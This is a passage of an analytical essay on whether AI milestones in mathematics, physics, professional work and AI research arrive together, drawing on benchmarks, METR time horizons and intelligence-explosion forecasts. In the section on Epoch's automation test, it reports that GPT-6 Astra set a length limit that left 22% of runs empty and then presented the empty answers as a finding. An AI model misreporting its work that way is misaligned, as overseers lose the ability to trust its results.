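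This approach would fail on long proofs if errors went unnoticed. A proof with 1,000 steps, each 99.9% likely to be right, has only a 37% chance of containing no mistake. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, catches mistakes by treating a proof as code. A small program called the kernel accepts the code only if each step follows from the axioms or from results it has already accepted. Mathematicians add finished results to a shared library, and the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean becomes easier and faster to use as the library grows.

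AI has made proofs in Lean much faster to write. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours, or 800 hours a page, to translate OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper into Lean. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. The ratio is nearly 8,000, but it compares people's working hours with elapsed time at a company that can run many copies of a model at once.

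The Riemann proof would have been almost impossible to assess without formal verification. It is 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers confirmed the proof within a day. Number theorists had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem matched that statement exactly. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

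A person has to check the wording of the formal statement because a computer can verify a correct proof of the wrong statement. When OpenAI published its October results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but by 10 October nobody had confirmed that all the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics.

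The other 58% are a reason to think Lean doesn't explain all of the success. A model can evidently find a good argument in ordinary language, even if the formal version comes later or is never written. Automatic marking probably mattered more in training than in the search for each proof, but outsiders can't be sure because OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results.

### Moravec and LeCun

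In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts much more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to get good at seeing and moving, so people do both without effort and don't realize how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people do it slowly and badly, which leaves more room for a machine to beat them.

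On Moravec's view, superhuman mathematics is a poor sign that a machine can do everything else. Mathematical skill is impressive in a person because few people have it, but that rarity reflects human brains rather than how hard mathematics is in general. His observation matters most for definitions that include physical work, such as HLMI, which could arrive long after superhuman mathematics. For definitions limited to cognitive work, it matters only where that work requires perception.

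Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues instead that language models succeed where everything relevant comes as discrete symbols, such as words, code and equations, but lack an understanding of the continuous physical world. A model can predict the next word by choosing from a finite list, whereas the next second of a video has endless possibilities, most of whose details don't matter. If LeCun is right, success with proofs, however great, would not lead to a machine that can do physical tasks such as clearing a dinner table.

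Legg's example of a model that speaks 150 languages but miscounts lines in a diagram fits both accounts. The accounts make different predictions about office work and choosing research problems, which both consist almost entirely of working with words and numbers. LeCun's argument gives no particular reason to expect AI to do badly at either.

### Physics followed as far as the calculations

The closest test of whether other abilities followed comes from theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in subjects from fluid flow to black holes. Each problem had a definite answer that nobody could guess. A world expert could typically solve a problem in their own subject in a day or less, but an expert in a neighbouring speciality would take much longer.

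Many contributors altered a problem they had already solved in print. In one case, the published calculation was for a five-dimensional spacetime and the new question was about a four-dimensional one. A human author of the original paper needed about a day to adapt the calculation. An AI had to work out which theory the terse question referred to, change the equations, and solve them numerically without making errors at the points where they break down. Two of the weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

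GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best released model at the time, solved 49 of the 50 when it could search the web and run code, at an average cost of under $3. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27. Astra still solved 46 without the internet, which suggests that it had memorized much of the physics literature. When the specialists rechecked several other apparent mistakes by Astra, they found that the errors were in their own solutions.

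With 50 problems and one run, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 90% and nearly 100%. Even 90% would be remarkable, because no physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of these problems. Chandra and colleagues conclude that some models may already surpass the best human researchers at concrete calculations.

Chandra and colleagues also report that AI agents working on their own have not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Before calculating anything, a physicist has to construct a theory, ask a good question about it, and turn that question into a calculation. When a problem is too hard, a good researcher looks for an easier one that is just as interesting. In their experience, current agents aren't good at this, and when asked for new problems, the agents dwell on details that a person might find dull. These are impressions from using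 the models, and other physicists may have had different experiences.

If the impressions are right, they suggest that LeCun's explanation is incomplete, because deciding which question to ask about a theory involves only symbols, not the physical world. Checkability explains them better, because a computer can mark a calculation but has no answer key for whether a question is interesting.

AI may be about as good at physics as at mathematics, and look better at mathematics because people have left it more problems that are ready to solve. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, so Alpöge and Claude didn't have to come up with it. Mathematicians have thousands of such statements still to prove, but nobody has written down an equally precise statement whose proof would settle how gravity fits together with quantum mechanics.

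### GPT-6 Astra's scores

Astra's results outside mathematics and physics are more mixed. The AGI Society collected these, most of them from OpenAI, in September 2026.

| Test | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics with definite answers | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
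| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work at a computer's command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Hard questions from many academic subjects | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Office processes | 41.4% |

In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When will AGI really have arrived?"), 吴 (2026) concludes from such scores that Astra approaches or surpasses people when the rules are clear and the answers can be checked, but often fails when the work is long and the goals are vague.

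That may well be true, but the percentages are weak evidence for it, because they also depend on how hard the questions are. If AutomationBench had used easier office tasks, Astra could have scored 90% instead of 41% without being any better at office work.

In physics, Astra scores 98% on the research problems in *TheoPhysEval* but only 90.4% on the university-level problems in *Physics* (2025). It is almost certainly not worse at coursework than at research. Wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions or strict marking could be lowering every good model's score on the university test. On that test alone, Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash look nearly equal, at 90.4% and 88.2%, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trails by 44 points on the research problems.

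Terminal-Bench doesn't fit 吴's pattern well either. Command-line work is among the most explicit kinds of work, and a program can check most of the results, yet Astra scores lower on Terminal-Bench than on OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer.

To learn whether one ability is ahead of another, researchers would have to give people the same tests. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench would put it far behind experienced office staff if they scored 95%, but level with them if they scored 40%. The comparison is easy on FrontierMath Tier 4, because most adults would score close to zero however long they had. The human baselines also have to come from the same version of a test. Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 can't be compared with the score of about 72% that people got on the original OSWorld in 2024, because the two versions use different sets of tasks.

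### One model for many subjects

The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but it could only play chess, so its victory gave almost no evidence about other abilities. 吴 recalls that some people still briefly thought general intelligence was close, both then and when AlphaGo won at Go.

Mathematics is different, because much of the progress came from general-purpose models. The 2024 olympiad programs were specialized, but language models replaced them in 2025. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October results each took, on average, about three hours of the computing that ChatGPT Pro customers use, though the result on the zeta function came from a separate procedure. Astra does research-level mathematics and physics, and it can operate a computer and write programs. So superhuman ability in one field appeared in a system with many other abilities, as people who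 expect the thresholds to coincide would predict.

According to the AGI Society, OpenAI found the Navier–Stokes proof with an internal model more capable than Astra, and used Astra to formalize it in Lean. Nobody outside the company can look up how well the internal model does office work. Claude models produced the Riemann proof with expert guidance. Because the best results come from several systems, there may be no single AI that can match them all.

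Learning mathematics may have made the models better at other things, because working through a proof teaches a model to plan, notice mistakes and try another route. But developers also train models directly on programming and computer use, and a better underlying model would improve at everything. Any of these three explanations could account for a model that is good at many subjects, so that range of ability doesn't show that mathematics was the cause. Only the first gives a reason to expect that more training in mathematics would help with tasks that nobody trained the model to do.

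Researchers can test whether learning mathematics improves other abilities by giving one of two identical models extra training in mathematics alone and comparing the two on everything else. Huan and colleagues did something similar in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), using an open model with 14 billion parameters. Its gains carried over well to other subjects after reinforcement learning on mathematics, but it often lost general abilities after training to imitate worked solutions. Most of the existing mathematics-trained models they examined also failed to transfer their gains. Gains can therefore transfer, depending on the training method, but a result from a small model in 2025 may not hold for the much larger models that proved theorems in 2026.

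Williams raises the possibility of a world in which AI solves the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding. The evidence so far is consistent with either that outcome or a short delay. The famous proofs date from the second half of 2026, so in December 2026 it is too early to distinguish a two-year lag in wedding planning from a lasting one. Mathematics went from a weak subject for AI to its strongest in about five years once developers could reliably mark the answers. Wedding plans are harder to mark because the only reliable judgment comes from the couple, once per wedding, when it is too late to try another plan.

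## Does matching professionals on tasks mean AI can do their jobs?

Most paid work, such as planning a wedding, has no single correct answer, so researchers usually test AI on it by asking professionals to judge the results. Similar-sounding tests have produced very different scores. In October 2025, one group found that the best AI matched or beat experienced professionals on nearly half of the tasks in its test. The same month, another group found that the best AI could complete 2.5% of freelance projects to a standard a client would accept.

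### Four tests of professional work

The higher score comes from *GDPval*, a test by OpenAI (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task requires one finished product, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet, and the tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. For a sample of 220 tasks, other experts compared the AI's version with the human one without knowing which was which. Each comparison took them over an hour.

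*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on 240 whole projects in fields including animation, architecture and game development. Most were bought from freelancers who had already completed them. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and a few took over 100. Evaluators compared the AI's files with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as the commissioned work.

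*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use human judges. Experts contributed past projects that had taken them days or weeks, and a program compares the AI's output with a reference that the expert supplied. The test can therefore include only work that a program can check. Copying a particular existing game was suitable, but "Design an RPG game with monsters" was not.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test, which covers more than 6,000 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each occupation involves. Workers with experience of the task gave AI responses more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 means a manager could use the response without edits.

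| Test | Tasks | Judges | Human comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Single products, about 7 hours each | Professionals, blind | An expert's version of the same product | 47.6% wins or ties (Claude Opus 4.1, October 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | Whole freelance projects | Trained evaluators and specialists | The freelancer's finished project | 2.5% accepted (best agent, October 2025) |
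| Agents' Last Exam | Projects of days or weeks with checkable results | A program | The expert's reference output | 59.3% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| O*NET study | Text-based tasks, mostly 1 to 10 hours | Workers who know the task | An imagined average worker | Above 70% usable as delivered, on 1.5-hour tasks (frontier models, third quarter of 2025) |

The GDPval and Remote Labor Index scores date from the launch of those tests, and AI has improved a great deal since. By November 2026, Hinchcliffe (2026) was describing AI in *The Looming Labor Cliff* as able to complete entire remote-work projects unassisted. But the difference between the two scores is still informative, because both come from models of the same generation.

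Agents' Last Exam shows how quickly such figures can go out of date. In June 2026 the best agent Sun and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, scored below 50% on the easiest tier and under 10% on the hardest. Three months later the AGI Society listed a score of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra. The programs that grade the test can give partial credit, so Astra may not have finished 59% of the projects.

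### Why the scores differ

Project length can't explain most of the difference, even though freelance projects take longer than GDPval tasks and so give an AI more chances to fail. Suppose an AI has a 47.6% chance of completing each seven hours of work. It would then complete about 30% of projects that take 11.5 hours, and a larger share of shorter ones. Half of the freelance projects took 11.5 hours or less, so the AI would complete at least 15% of the whole set, but the best agent completed 2.5%.

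The type of work probably matters more. Mazeika and colleagues point out that earlier tests of AI agents concentrated on software, research and writing, where models already did fairly well. Freelancers sell a lot of design, video and audio, which an AI has to look at or listen to in order to judge its quality.

Neither test covers a whole job. GDPval puts all the necessary context into the request and leaves out work that requires proprietary software, a lot of unwritten knowledge or talking to other people. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context. They also included an occupation if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital, so up to 40% of a job could lie outside the test. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that involve dealing with the client. An AI could therefore get full marks on both tests and still be very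 bad at finding out what a client wants when the request is vague.

Even within GDPval, it isn't obvious what score would count as matching professionals. If two equally good experts tied in a share t of comparisons, each would win or tie (1 + t)/2 of the time, or 55% with 10% ties. A win rate also counts all losses equally. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, which an employer could tolerate, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed the instructions.

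The O*NET study has a different problem, because nobody rated any human work. Across all 41 models, 60% of responses were usable without edits and 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's. If the raters had a realistic idea of the average, about half of human work would also fall short of it, so the second figure doesn't mean that half the responses were failures. The researchers also used GPT-4 to select tasks on which AI would cut the time needed by at least 10%, so the sample favours tasks that suit AI.

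AI's success rate was lowest in legal work, at 49.8%, and highest in installation, maintenance and repair, at 69.0%. But the study leaves out purely physical tasks, which are most of what a plumber does, so the higher rate doesn't mean AI is closer to replacing plumbers than lawyers.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizons measure professional ability by how long a task takes skilled people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays software engineers and other specialists to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI six times on every task and fits a curve, which one can write as

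chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)<sup>β</sup>),

where t is the human time, H is the time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is 50%. The AI usually finishes much faster than the person, so a horizon of two hours describes how hard the task is and not how long the AI works on it.

By early 2026, METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the best models well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing one mistake in its statistical model had cut its horizon estimates for recent AIs by up to 20%.

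METR therefore added harder tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new tasks with checkable answers (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). They estimated that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

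The same proportional increase in time horizon isn't equally hard at every point on this scale, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, while above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

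Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the chart of these horizons as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR itself rejects that inference. An AI with an eight-hour horizon can often do what a new hire or an outside contractor could do in that time, but an employee who already knows the project would get much more done. Most of the tasks also come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and results that a program can score.

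### More reliable, or in another field

Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. These two points imply a β of about 0.8. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the horizon would be about 4 minutes at 95%.

Six months later, METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon had grown about sixfold, but the 80% horizon only two and a half times. METR considers the two trends very similar over the longer run, and it later reduced some of its estimates, including the 14.5 hours. Still, a forecaster shouldn't assume that the ratio between the two horizons will stay constant.

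If horizons grow tenfold a year, each factor of ten between two horizons means a one-year delay. At that rate, requiring 80% success would have meant a delay of about nine months based on GPT-5's figures and fourteen months based on Claude Opus 4.6's.

The same conversion works between fields. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizon is a thousandth of software's would be three years behind if it improved as fast. If its horizon doubled only once a year, it would need ten years to reach software's current level.

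The main uncertainty is whether other fields improve as fast. Some of METR's new tasks require judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are getting better at tasks that are hard to score. The evidence supports a delay, but two poor results aren't enough to estimate how long it will be.

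Data from inside AI companies suggest that even their own research is a separate field in this sense. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI. The horizons estimated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons grow tenfold a year, the internal ones are about a year and a half behind. However, the longer horizons were extrapolated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than measured by METR, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than such extrapolations predict. If that continued, the delay would get longer.

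### Crashing waves and rising tides

In the O*NET study, success depends so little on length that a time horizon is almost meaningless. For all the models together, Mertens and colleagues estimate that

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log<sub>10</sub>(human time in minutes).

This gives a success rate of 73% on a one-minute task and 57% on a ten-hour task. The curve falls to 50% at about 100 hours, so by METR's definition the average model has a horizon of two and a half working weeks. But the model doesn't reach 80% even on one-minute tasks. GPT-5's curve on METR's tasks is about seven times as steep.

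How steeply AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer affects how abruptly AI would cross a threshold. If it falls steeply, a new model goes from failing nearly all tasks of a certain length to completing nearly all of them, which Mertens and colleagues call a crashing wave. If it falls gradually, each new model does slightly better on tasks of every length, which they call a rising tide. They find a rising tide, with success rates increasing by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

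They also report that the length of task models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, even faster than METR's figure. Both descriptions fit the same progress, because success falls so slowly as tasks get longer that a gain of only about two percentage points doubles the length. Doubling every few months therefore does not by itself mean that AI will suddenly replace workers, since the improvement in success rate behind each doubling depends on how steep the curve is.

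The true curve may be steeper than this one, because people disagree about what a manager would accept and misjudge how long tasks take. Both kinds of error shrink the measured difference between short and long tasks. METR's tasks may instead make the curve look too steep, since a program that fails because of one bug can score zero even if a person would have said it was nearly right.

If the recent pace of progress continues, Mertens and colleagues expect that by 2030 AI will complete 88 to 97% of these tasks to a minimally sufficient standard and do better than an average worker on 78 to 91%. They consider that pace an optimistic assumption. These figures cover only single written responses to tasks that a person has already chosen and explained.

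### From code to software

Programming is the best field for comparing success at tasks with finished output, because programmers adopted AI early and leave public records of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined data from more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with records of their AI use. It compared developers who adopted each type of AI tool with similar developers who hadn't.

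Coding activity, measured in saved changes, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers also had agents they could direct in conversation, and by 180% with agents that work on their own. According to MIT Sloan, projects rose by 50% and software releases by only 30%. Quartz (2026) reports 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases for the same study. In both accounts, releases rose much less than coding activity.

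Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work that people still do, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. That corresponds to an exponent of −3 in the generalized mean from the discussion of weak links. If, for illustration, the two inputs have equal weight and human effort stays the same, multiplying AI's contribution by 2.8 raises output by 24%, and an unlimited contribution from AI would raise it by 26%. In this model, better coding agents would hardly help, and nearly all further progress would have to come from AI taking over the work that people still do.

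The number of releases is an imperfect measure of output, since a release may contain more than it used to. The researchers also checked app stores and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage. Total usage is weak evidence of AI's abilities, because people have limited time for apps and even an excellent new one mostly takes time from the others.

### Missing ability and slow adoption

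If AI can do a task and the economy doesn't change, the obvious explanations are that AI can't do the rest of the job, or that it can but employers haven't yet made use of it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasize the second. In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), they argue that no capability threshold will bring sudden economic effects, because an invention has to become a product, firms have to learn to use it, and whole industries have to reorganize around it, which can only happen as fast as people and institutions change. Factory owners had electric motors for decades before they redesigned their factories to take advantage of them. On this view, if a company announced AGI tomorrow, other businesses would have no particular reason to change their plans.

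The main reply is that earlier technologies were tools, whereas an AI that could do nearly a whole job would add workers. An employer has to redesign a factory to benefit from a motor but already knows how to take on staff. Dwarkesh Patel made this point in his December 2025 essay, arguing that an AI that really resembled a human employee would be easier to take on than a person because it could read all of a company's messages and documents within minutes and share what it learned with its copies. He therefore thinks that AI has spread slowly because it lacks abilities that employers need, and that pointing to slow adoption is an excuse.

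A calculation with GDPval's figures shows that a sudden change could come when employers stop checking the AI's work. Suppose an expert takes seven hours to do a task and one hour to check an AI's attempt, and does the task personally if the attempt isn't good enough. If 47.6% of attempts are good enough, the expert spends 1 + 0.524 × 7, or about 4.7 hours, per task and works one and a half times as fast. If every attempt is good enough, the expert works seven times as fast, which is the limit as long as a person checks everything. If the employer stops checking, the task takes no human time, and output depends on how many copies of the AI the employer can afford to run.

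So the threshold in the reply is real, but an AI can't cross it by ability alone. When an employer stops checking the AI's work depends on how reliable the AI is, and also on who is liable for its mistakes, what regulators allow and what customers will accept. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that these things change slowly, which is true of surgery but much less true of chart-making.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a small test in which Epoch AI gave leading models its own regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards it applies to staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on the length of answers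 so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented the empty answers as a finding about the models it was testing.

Slow adoption can't explain these results. Epoch's staff study AI, had the newest models and were trying to hand over their work. When a model met the standard for one task, making basic charts, they removed that task from the test and began to automate it in their daily work. The change was sudden, but nobody outside Epoch would have noticed it. If other employers do the same, AI could take over thousands of tasks abruptly, one at a time, while the economy as a whole changes gradually.

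Most employers are slower than Epoch. An executive survey summarized by Orrell (2026) in *THE DAILY SCRAPE* found that 78% of firms use AI, but executives put its effect on employment over three years at close to zero and its contribution to productivity growth at 0.2 percentage points a year. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*, cite a consultancy's surveys in which 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year; a year later, 14% said it had. They also report that only 32% of US employees use AI often.

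These surveys fit either explanation. An employee may use AI rarely because it can't do most of the job, or because nobody has worked out how to use it in their work. But the explanations predict different results for firms that use the same model. If adoption is the obstacle, firms that reorganize their work around the model should do much better than those that just buy access to it. If ability is the obstacle, reorganizing should help little, and both groups should improve when a better model arrives.

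## Would automated AI research close the remaining gaps?

AI companies are unusually keen to reorganize their work around AI, and they most want to hand over AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If AI takes over the rest, it could still cross thresholds of very different difficulty in quick succession, because each model would help build the next.

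Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI does more of the research as it improves, and that research improves AI further. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, one developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. How far this would close the gaps depends on how much it would speed up progress and which abilities would improve.

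### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model is the forecast that deals most directly with the thresholds. AI Futures Project released it on 31 December 2025 and has since revised it. The model simulates the loop in three stages.

The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, which can replace a leading company's whole coding staff. The forecasters extrapolate METR's time horizons and guess how long a horizon such an AI would need. They then adjust the resulting date because growth in compute and hiring may slow, AI already speeds up some research, and horizons may grow faster than exponentially. The last adjustment matters a great deal, because an AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches.

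Faster coding lets a company set up its experiments sooner, but someone still has to choose the experiments and learn from the results. The model's term for this skill is "research taste". The second stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches the best human researcher's. How long the stage lasts depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste is when the stage begins, and how quickly it improves.

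Evidence about AI's current research taste is mixed. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research cited by AI Futures Project, Claude Opus 5 did about as well as human experts on research judgments that can be checked. But newer models failed to plan research projects to Epoch AI's standards.

In the third stage, AI does all the research. Ideas become harder to find, but AI also gets better at finding them. Let r be the number of times that AI's research ability doubles when the total research effort doubles, and let b be the length of each doubling divided by the length of the one before. Then

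b = 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup>.

If r is above 1, b is below 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last. In the model's median case, r is about 0.79, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. The doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations.

These figures count only improvements in taste. The full simulations also include growing compute and some further help from automated coding, so AI can move quickly from one threshold to the next even if b is somewhat above 1.

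Eli Lifland, who helped develop the model, used it to estimate the time from Automated Coder to ASI. With his settings, the simulations gave a 26% chance that this step would take less than a year and a 43% chance that it would take less than three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Any ASI would also count as a TED-AI, so TED-AI is at least as likely to arrive within those periods.

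The simulations mainly track AI's ability to do AI research, whereas TED-AI and ASI require ability at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Futures Project calls its translation from research ability to general ability "very rough". For this calculation, it treats a TED-AI as a system that could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months and the resources of a large technology company. The translation assumes that general ability rises with research ability, so a short gap in the simulations isn't independent evidence that the two would rise together.

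### The forecasts since December 2025

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved the forecast dates for the thresholds earlier but didn't narrow the gaps between them much. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier.

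In August, AI Futures Project added two more ways to estimate when the Automated Coder might arrive. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, to an amount such an AI might bring in. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, or how many times faster software engineers work with AI.

Kokotajlo's median guesses are that uplift is now 2, that its excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The starting point is very uncertain. If uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible value, the same calculation would give 44 months.

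The new methods and the old one gave similar dates, and the overall forecast moved slightly earlier. This agreement made the authors somewhat more confident, though they admit they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views. All three methods estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, but none measures how long the later steps would take.

The August version adds to those later steps the time needed to train a new model before a software improvement takes effect. This makes the path to ASI somewhat slower and a very fast path less likely. Brendan Halstead, the third author, also allowed for unforeseen delays by adding a 25% chance that the step from Automated Coder to TED-AI must take at least six months. But he thought automated hardware research would make a step of five years or more quite unlikely. All three authors now forecast what would happen if AI developed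 as fast as is technically feasible, so regulation or a deliberate pause could make the gaps longer than they forecast. By 24 November, AI Futures Project had published no later update to its timelines.

### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and one of them, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa pointed this out in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026). Kwa's alternative model has eight parameters, does not use time horizons, and is based on deliberately cautious assumptions. In this model, AI never automates all of AI research.

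If AI automates a fraction f of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies the effective amount of research labor by 1/(1 − f), as in Amdahl's law. Kwa estimates that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026. In the median simulation of Kwa's model, f passes 99% in 2032, which multiplies effective labor by 100. But the model assumes sharply diminishing returns to labor. With an exponent of 0.2, within Kwa's range, 100 times as much labor produces only 2.5 times as much research. Growth in compute contributes more, and in most simulations research output still rises between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035.

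Kwa's model doesn't include superhuman research taste or the step to ASI, so it can't confirm Lifland's probabilities. But it suggests that AI could become extremely capable in the early 2030s without an explosion, because compute keeps growing while AI takes over more of the work. Several thresholds might then fall within a few years of one another even if the doublings never got faster.

### Would each doubling be faster?

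In a worked example, Chan and colleagues average estimates from three subfields of AI research and find that, after full automation, each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, then after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

The table compares this with the AI Futures Model and with the same group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. The doublings measure slightly different things, so only the broad contrast matters. If the first doubling takes one unit of time, the first ten take (1 − b<sup>10</sup>)/(1 − b) units.

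| Estimate | b | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | About 0.7 | 3.2 |
| Chan and colleagues' example | 0.76 | 3.9 |
| Steady doubling | 1 | 10 |
| AI Futures Model, median case, taste alone | 1.2 | 26 |

A small difference in b separates an explosion from a slowdown, and researchers don't have good enough data to tell which to expect. In two of the three subfields, the 90% interval for r includes values below 1. The data also come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from bigger computers.

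Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides r into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much research it does per unit of compute. Both must improve fast enough for progress to keep accelerating, because a million copies of a mediocre researcher can't replace a brilliant one, and a brilliant AI that is very expensive to run can't replace many people. The lower of the two returns must exceed 1, and Tadepalli estimates them at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of the simulations, and efficiency has the lower return in 80% of them.

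In Tadepalli's model, AI never automates every research task, but progress can still accelerate if the share left to people shrinks quickly enough. This is also a reply to the common objection that the last few tasks AI can't do will hold up progress.

In 2026, AI was probably still not speeding up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since coding agents launched, and they think the figure has been rising. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), list several reasons why an acceleration might not last, find none overwhelming, and conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid one.

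### Compute, data and time

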